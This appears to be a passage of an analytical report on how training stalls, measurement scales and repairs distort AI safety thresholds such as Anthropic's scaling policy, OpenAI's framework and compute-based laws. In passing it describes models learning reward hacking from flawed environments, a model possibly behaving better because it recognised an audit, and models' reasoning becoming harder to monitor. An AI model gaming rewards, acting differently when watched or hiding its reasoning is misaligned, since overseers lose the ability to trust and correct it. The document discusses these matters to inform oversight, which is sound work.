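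Time horizons have the same problem. METR charts them on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally. On a scale of minutes, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance on Opus 4.5 than all previous AI progress combined, which few people believe. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the logarithmic scale on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails over part of the range. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

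The best models crossed the easy stretch during 2024, as their time horizon rose from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 minutes for o1 in December. Some of that year's acceleration may therefore have come from the tasks rather than the models. By the same reasoning, the growth from 39 to 289 minutes in 2025 took more improvement per doubling than the growth in 2024.

Lewis's argument still allows some claims about speed. If progress stops completely, no new model beats the old ones on any scale. Comparing two developers over the same range of scores also doesn't require every point to represent an equal gain in capability. OpenAI's score on the index rose from 128.3 with GPT-4o to 142.3 with o1 in seven months. Anthropic's rose from 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 141.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in eight months. OpenAI started lower, finished higher and took less time, so if the scores rank the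 models correctly, it was faster regardless of how much capability each point represents.

The overall record passes each level only once, so this kind of comparison cannot show whether the field as a whole has sped up or slowed down. Any claim that the field's progress has halved depends on the scale used to measure it, so people using different scales can disagree even when they all read the data correctly.

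## What a wrong diagnosis does to safety thresholds

AI companies and governments increasingly tie safety requirements to measures of AI progress. When one of these measures levels off, the people responsible for safety have to decide whether to keep preparing for the next threshold. If they mistake a fixable training problem for a real limit, they may not have enough time to prepare once progress resumes. The opposite mistake leads them to prepare for models that don't arrive.

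### Levels, rates and inputs

A threshold can depend on a level (what a model can do), a rate (how fast models are improving) or an input (usually training compute).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research, one based on the level of capability and the other on the rate of progress. The level condition is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The rate condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

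Anthropic has defined this rate in different ways. In March 2025 it defined the rate in terms of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so a doubled rate meant roughly thousandfold growth in a year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the rate meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of its researchers. The difference is large. In the formula Tadepalli used to reassess METR's findings, doubling labour with compute fixed speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46.

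OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent, or if developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also considers both the pace of AI progress and what a model can do. One threshold is reached when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when a model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost.

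Laws mostly base their thresholds on inputs such as training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, according to 机器之心.

| Kind of threshold | Examples | During a stall | After a repair |
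|---|---|---|---|
| Level | OpenAI's "High", a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers | Seems further away | May arrive almost at once |
| Rate | Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's fivefold speedup | Seems further away | Catching up can look like acceleration |
| Input | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California and New York | No change, since a failed run uses as much compute as a good one | No change, though the model is more capable |

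### Three months instead of seven years

Suppose a capability index stands at 160 and normally rises 14 points a year. A company has promised to have new safeguards ready when the index reaches 174, which should happen in 12 months. Building them takes nine months, so the team plans to start in month three.

The team starts on time, but the index doesn't rise in the first six months. The planners decide that the method has reached its limit. They now expect the index to grow by 2 points a year and take seven years to gain the remaining 14 points, so they move the team to other work. In month nine, engineers find and fix a fault in training. The next model is back on the old trend line, at 170.5, and the last 3.5 points take three months. The index reaches 174 in month 12, as originally planned. But the team still had six months of work left in month nine, so the safeguards are three months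 late.

The time left after a repair depends on how much of the lost ground the company recovers.

| Effect of the repair in month nine | Index | Months until 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend line | 170.5 | 3 |
| Recovery of half the lost ground | 165.25 | 7.5 |
| Return to the old rate of growth only | 160 | 12 |

A full recovery is plausible if researchers kept finding improvements during the stall and only the large training runs were failing. If the fault also delayed research, the company may get back only its old rate of capability growth.

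The planners had little basis for their seven-year estimate. If one model appears each quarter and scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope of a line through the two models released during the stall has a standard error of 17 points a year. A measured slope of 2 points a year is therefore compatible with a true slope of 14.

OpenAI's loss record would have misled forecasters in the same way. In April 2025, its newest model, o3, had a loss of 0.902. If the loss had kept falling at METR's estimate of the old rate, 0.022 a year, it would have reached 0.80 around the end of 2029. On METR's later trend line, it reached 0.80 in about August 2026, more than three years earlier.

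Now suppose the limit is real and the planners wrongly expect a repair. The team finishes the safeguards in month 12, when the index stands at 161. At 2 points a year, the index reaches 174 only in month 90, so the safeguards are ready six and a half years early. If the team costs $1 million a month, the last six months of work cost $6 million. Upkeep of $100,000 a month until month 90 adds $7.8 million. Some of the work may also be out of date by then.

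The company can limit this loss by stopping the upkeep at any time, and it has more reason to stop as each new model on the slow trend makes a repair look less likely. A company whose safeguards are late has worse choices, because it must either use a model above the threshold before the safeguards are finished or hold the model back for three months while competitors continue.

If K is the cost of unneeded preparation and H is the harm from being late, continuing is the better choice when the probability of a repair is greater than

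K/(K + H)

If being late would do ten times as much harm as the preparation costs, planners should keep preparing whenever the chance of a repair exceeds 1 in 11. That threshold rises if preparing means something more expensive than building safeguards, such as stopping development altogether. If the cost equalled the harm, planners should keep preparing only if a repair were more likely than not.

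Averaging the two forecasts does not solve the problem. In month six, the threshold is either six months away or 84. If both are equally likely, the average is 45 months, and a plan built around it would be 39 months late in the first case and 39 months early in the second.

### When catching up looks like acceleration

A repair can also trigger a rate threshold even if the pace of research hasn't changed. In the example, the index gains 24.5 points in the year after the fix, 1.75 times the normal 14. If the stall had lasted a full year and the company had recovered all the lost ground, the gain would have been 28 points, double the normal amount. In general, full recovery from a stall of s years makes progress over the following year look 1 + s times as fast as normal.

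A badly chosen baseline exaggerates this. OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in 2026, which would have far exceeded a simple doubling threshold even if the whole change came from repairs and a backlog of old ideas. Anthropic's rule has some protection against this error. According to Zinner, the company compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. A past stall cannot lower the second baseline. The rule also requires AI to be a plausible cause, so somebody has to diagnose the acceleration before the threshold can apply.

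Stalls can also hide an acceleration. If progress speeds up to 28 points a year but a training fault halts it for six months, the index gains 14 points that year and looks normal.

Anthropic's recent record shows how hard it is to apply a rate threshold. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

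On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Eight days earlier it had admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after the fact. Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. But it makes the threshold depend on forecasts, and a company that mistakes a fixable training problem for a real plateau will forecast too little progress. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts because it redacted METR's account of them.

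A false alarm under this policy would not be very burdensome. Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development activity, using AI to look for security threats, and testing its models' alignment more systematically, but it does not promise to stop development. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### A shared limit on loss

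In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss would summarise a broad range of abilities in a single number and would reach a ceiling more slowly than most benchmarks. It could also give warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

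Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties with using loss as a measure. Losses are hard to compare between companies, and a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. Loss also misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a falling limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

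Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change the learning-rate schedule at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To get a lower score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

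He also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A scoring flaw in one training environment can teach a model to seek high scores by bad means. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

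As evidence, Kaplan published results from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak support. With only four models, all from one company, we can't separate the effect of a better base from other differences between them. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better just for the audit.

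Falling loss also carries a risk, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too, and still considers unlimited reinforcement learning the greater danger.

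His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures: general capability once all training is finished, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It would work alongside Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

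Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would leave a large gap. But a capability index can be measured only after the company has trained the model, and the index's scale and benchmarks are open to dispute. Loss provides an earlier warning. The two measures also fail in different circumstances, since the index kept rising through OpenAI's pretraining stall, while loss showed the later improvement in pretraining more clearly.

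### Gaming and overhang

Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, support a limit on loss but think other ways of slowing development would work better. They give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the loss on a token with zero probability is −ln(0).

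Auditors would notice that trick, but smaller ones could be enough. A model's loss would rise from 0.68 to 0.70 if every correct token became 2% less likely, or if 1% of them became about seven times less likely. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear, such as when a company stops training models to predict one token at a time.

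Larsen and colleagues are more worried about overhang, the unused progress that builds up under a limit. Suppose a limit holds the index at 174 for a year, and research continues at 60% of its normal pace because nobody can test ideas in large models. When the limit ends, companies have 8.4 points of unused progress, so the index jumps to 182.4. It reaches 188 less than five months later. Without the limit, it would have reached 188 after 12 months, so the limit causes a delay of about five months. If research had not slowed, the index would have jumped directly to 188 when the limit ended, with no delay.

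A repaired stall works the same way. In the planning example, nine months of research at the normal pace produced 10.5 points of progress that did not appear in any model's results until the repair, after which all of it did. In both cases, the measured level is lower than what the company could soon achieve, and the gap grows the longer the flat period lasts.

With an agreed limit, however, everyone knows that there is a backlog and when companies may use it, and regulators can lift the limit gradually. During a stall, even the company may not know that it has a backlog. Once it finds the fault, it has a strong commercial incentive to use the whole backlog immediately.

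Other ways of slowing AI also create overhangs. Companies that move computers away from capability research can move them back, and if they delay using a finished model, its abilities are ready when the delay ends. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time it gains. They would prefer a limit that also restricts research on pretraining methods. They warn that current base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to prevent it.

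### What low training compute means for the laws

Some 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier even though they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan. A per-model threshold of 10^26 operations therefore misses some of the world's most capable models, although Anthropic's largest may still exceed it. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

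The EU's lower threshold has held up better, because a model can be under 10^26 and still well over 10^25. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for American laws to move to 10^25 too. This would help temporarily. If methods become 1.9 times as efficient each year, as Patel and Han estimated for 2019 to 2025, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 3.6 years. If efficiency triples each year, the same drop takes 2.1 years.

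Another weakness of compute thresholds is that fixing a training problem can make a model much better without adding to the training compute that counts toward them. The EU law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computer clusters. One proposal, called Plan A, would make progress in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, typical of a good AI chip from 2022, would need company from about 29,000 others to complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. For 10^25, about 2,900 chips would be enough, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide.

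Compute limits still have some value. Kaplan says compute may be the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final training run. Counting a company's total research compute would include all of these uses, while a threshold for each run does not. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

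### Designing thresholds for uncertain trends

Safeguards against a particular danger should depend on the level of capability a model has reached. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous whether it gained that ability quickly or slowly. The rate of progress is more useful for deciding how much notice to expect. It is too uncertain to use as a trigger, since the estimate can depend on a judgement about when the trend changed. Anthropic's two estimates for Mythos Preview were 1.86 and 4.28, so only one of them would meet a trigger set at a doubling. The company is still working on how to regulate speed and plans to publish a policy framework on it by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

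For a level threshold, planners can include a margin for catching up. Work on safeguards should continue without a break if

current level + ground a repair could recover + growth while the work is finished ≥ threshold

In month six of the example, the index is at 160, which is 7 points below its old trend. Adding 7 points for a possible recovery to that trend and another 7 for growth during the remaining six months of work brings the total to 174, which leaves no time to spare. Without the margin for recovery, the total would be 167, and even planners who expected the old growth rate to return immediately would think they could safely pause for six months.

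This margin needs a cap. If it kept growing for as long as the curve stayed flat, planners could never relax it, even when the limit was real. One reasonable cap is the capability level of the best rival model. Another is the forecast the company made from small models before the run, if its past forecasts have been accurate. Planners should reduce the margin as repairs fail and other developers stall at the same level.

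Anthropic's first policy included a fixed margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company reported that, in one area, it could not predict capabilities confidently enough to design its tests around this margin and had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was small because capabilities were improving smoothly. At growth of 35-fold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about six months. The margin would not have covered a release like the one that may have happened at OpenAI, where a two-year backlog and ten times the compute would together equal a 35-fold increase.

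Several measures help only if they do not all fail together. Suppose each of three measures detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others. If an alarm from any one of them is enough to trigger action, they detect 99% of dangers but give a false alarm 27% of the time. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but they detect only 51% of dangers. In practice, a training fault lowers most of a model's scores together, so three benchmarks may be little better than one.

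Measures of how a company works are a better complement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A breakdown of OpenAI's compute could have shown outsiders in 2025 whether the company had tried and failed to improve pretraining or had simply used its compute for reinforcement learning.

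Companies could also disclose failed runs. The public record consists mainly of released models, so outsiders can't tell a run that diverged from one that nobody attempted. For each large run, a useful disclosure would give the forecast, the compute used, the final loss, and any fault that engineers found later. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows that a company can publish much of this. A company at the frontier has more to lose, because competitors would learn from its failures and repairs which approaches to avoid and what works.

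Confidential access for outside evaluators avoids most of this problem. Mowshowitz reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The access seems to have made a difference, since METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles that Amodei wants in legislation, along with a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human control.

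Evaluators can inform the public only if they are allowed to publish their findings, and METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic. But even a very short statement would help diagnose a stall. An evaluator could confirm whether a company's latest large training run met the forecast the company made from smaller runs, without revealing the forecast, the loss or the method.
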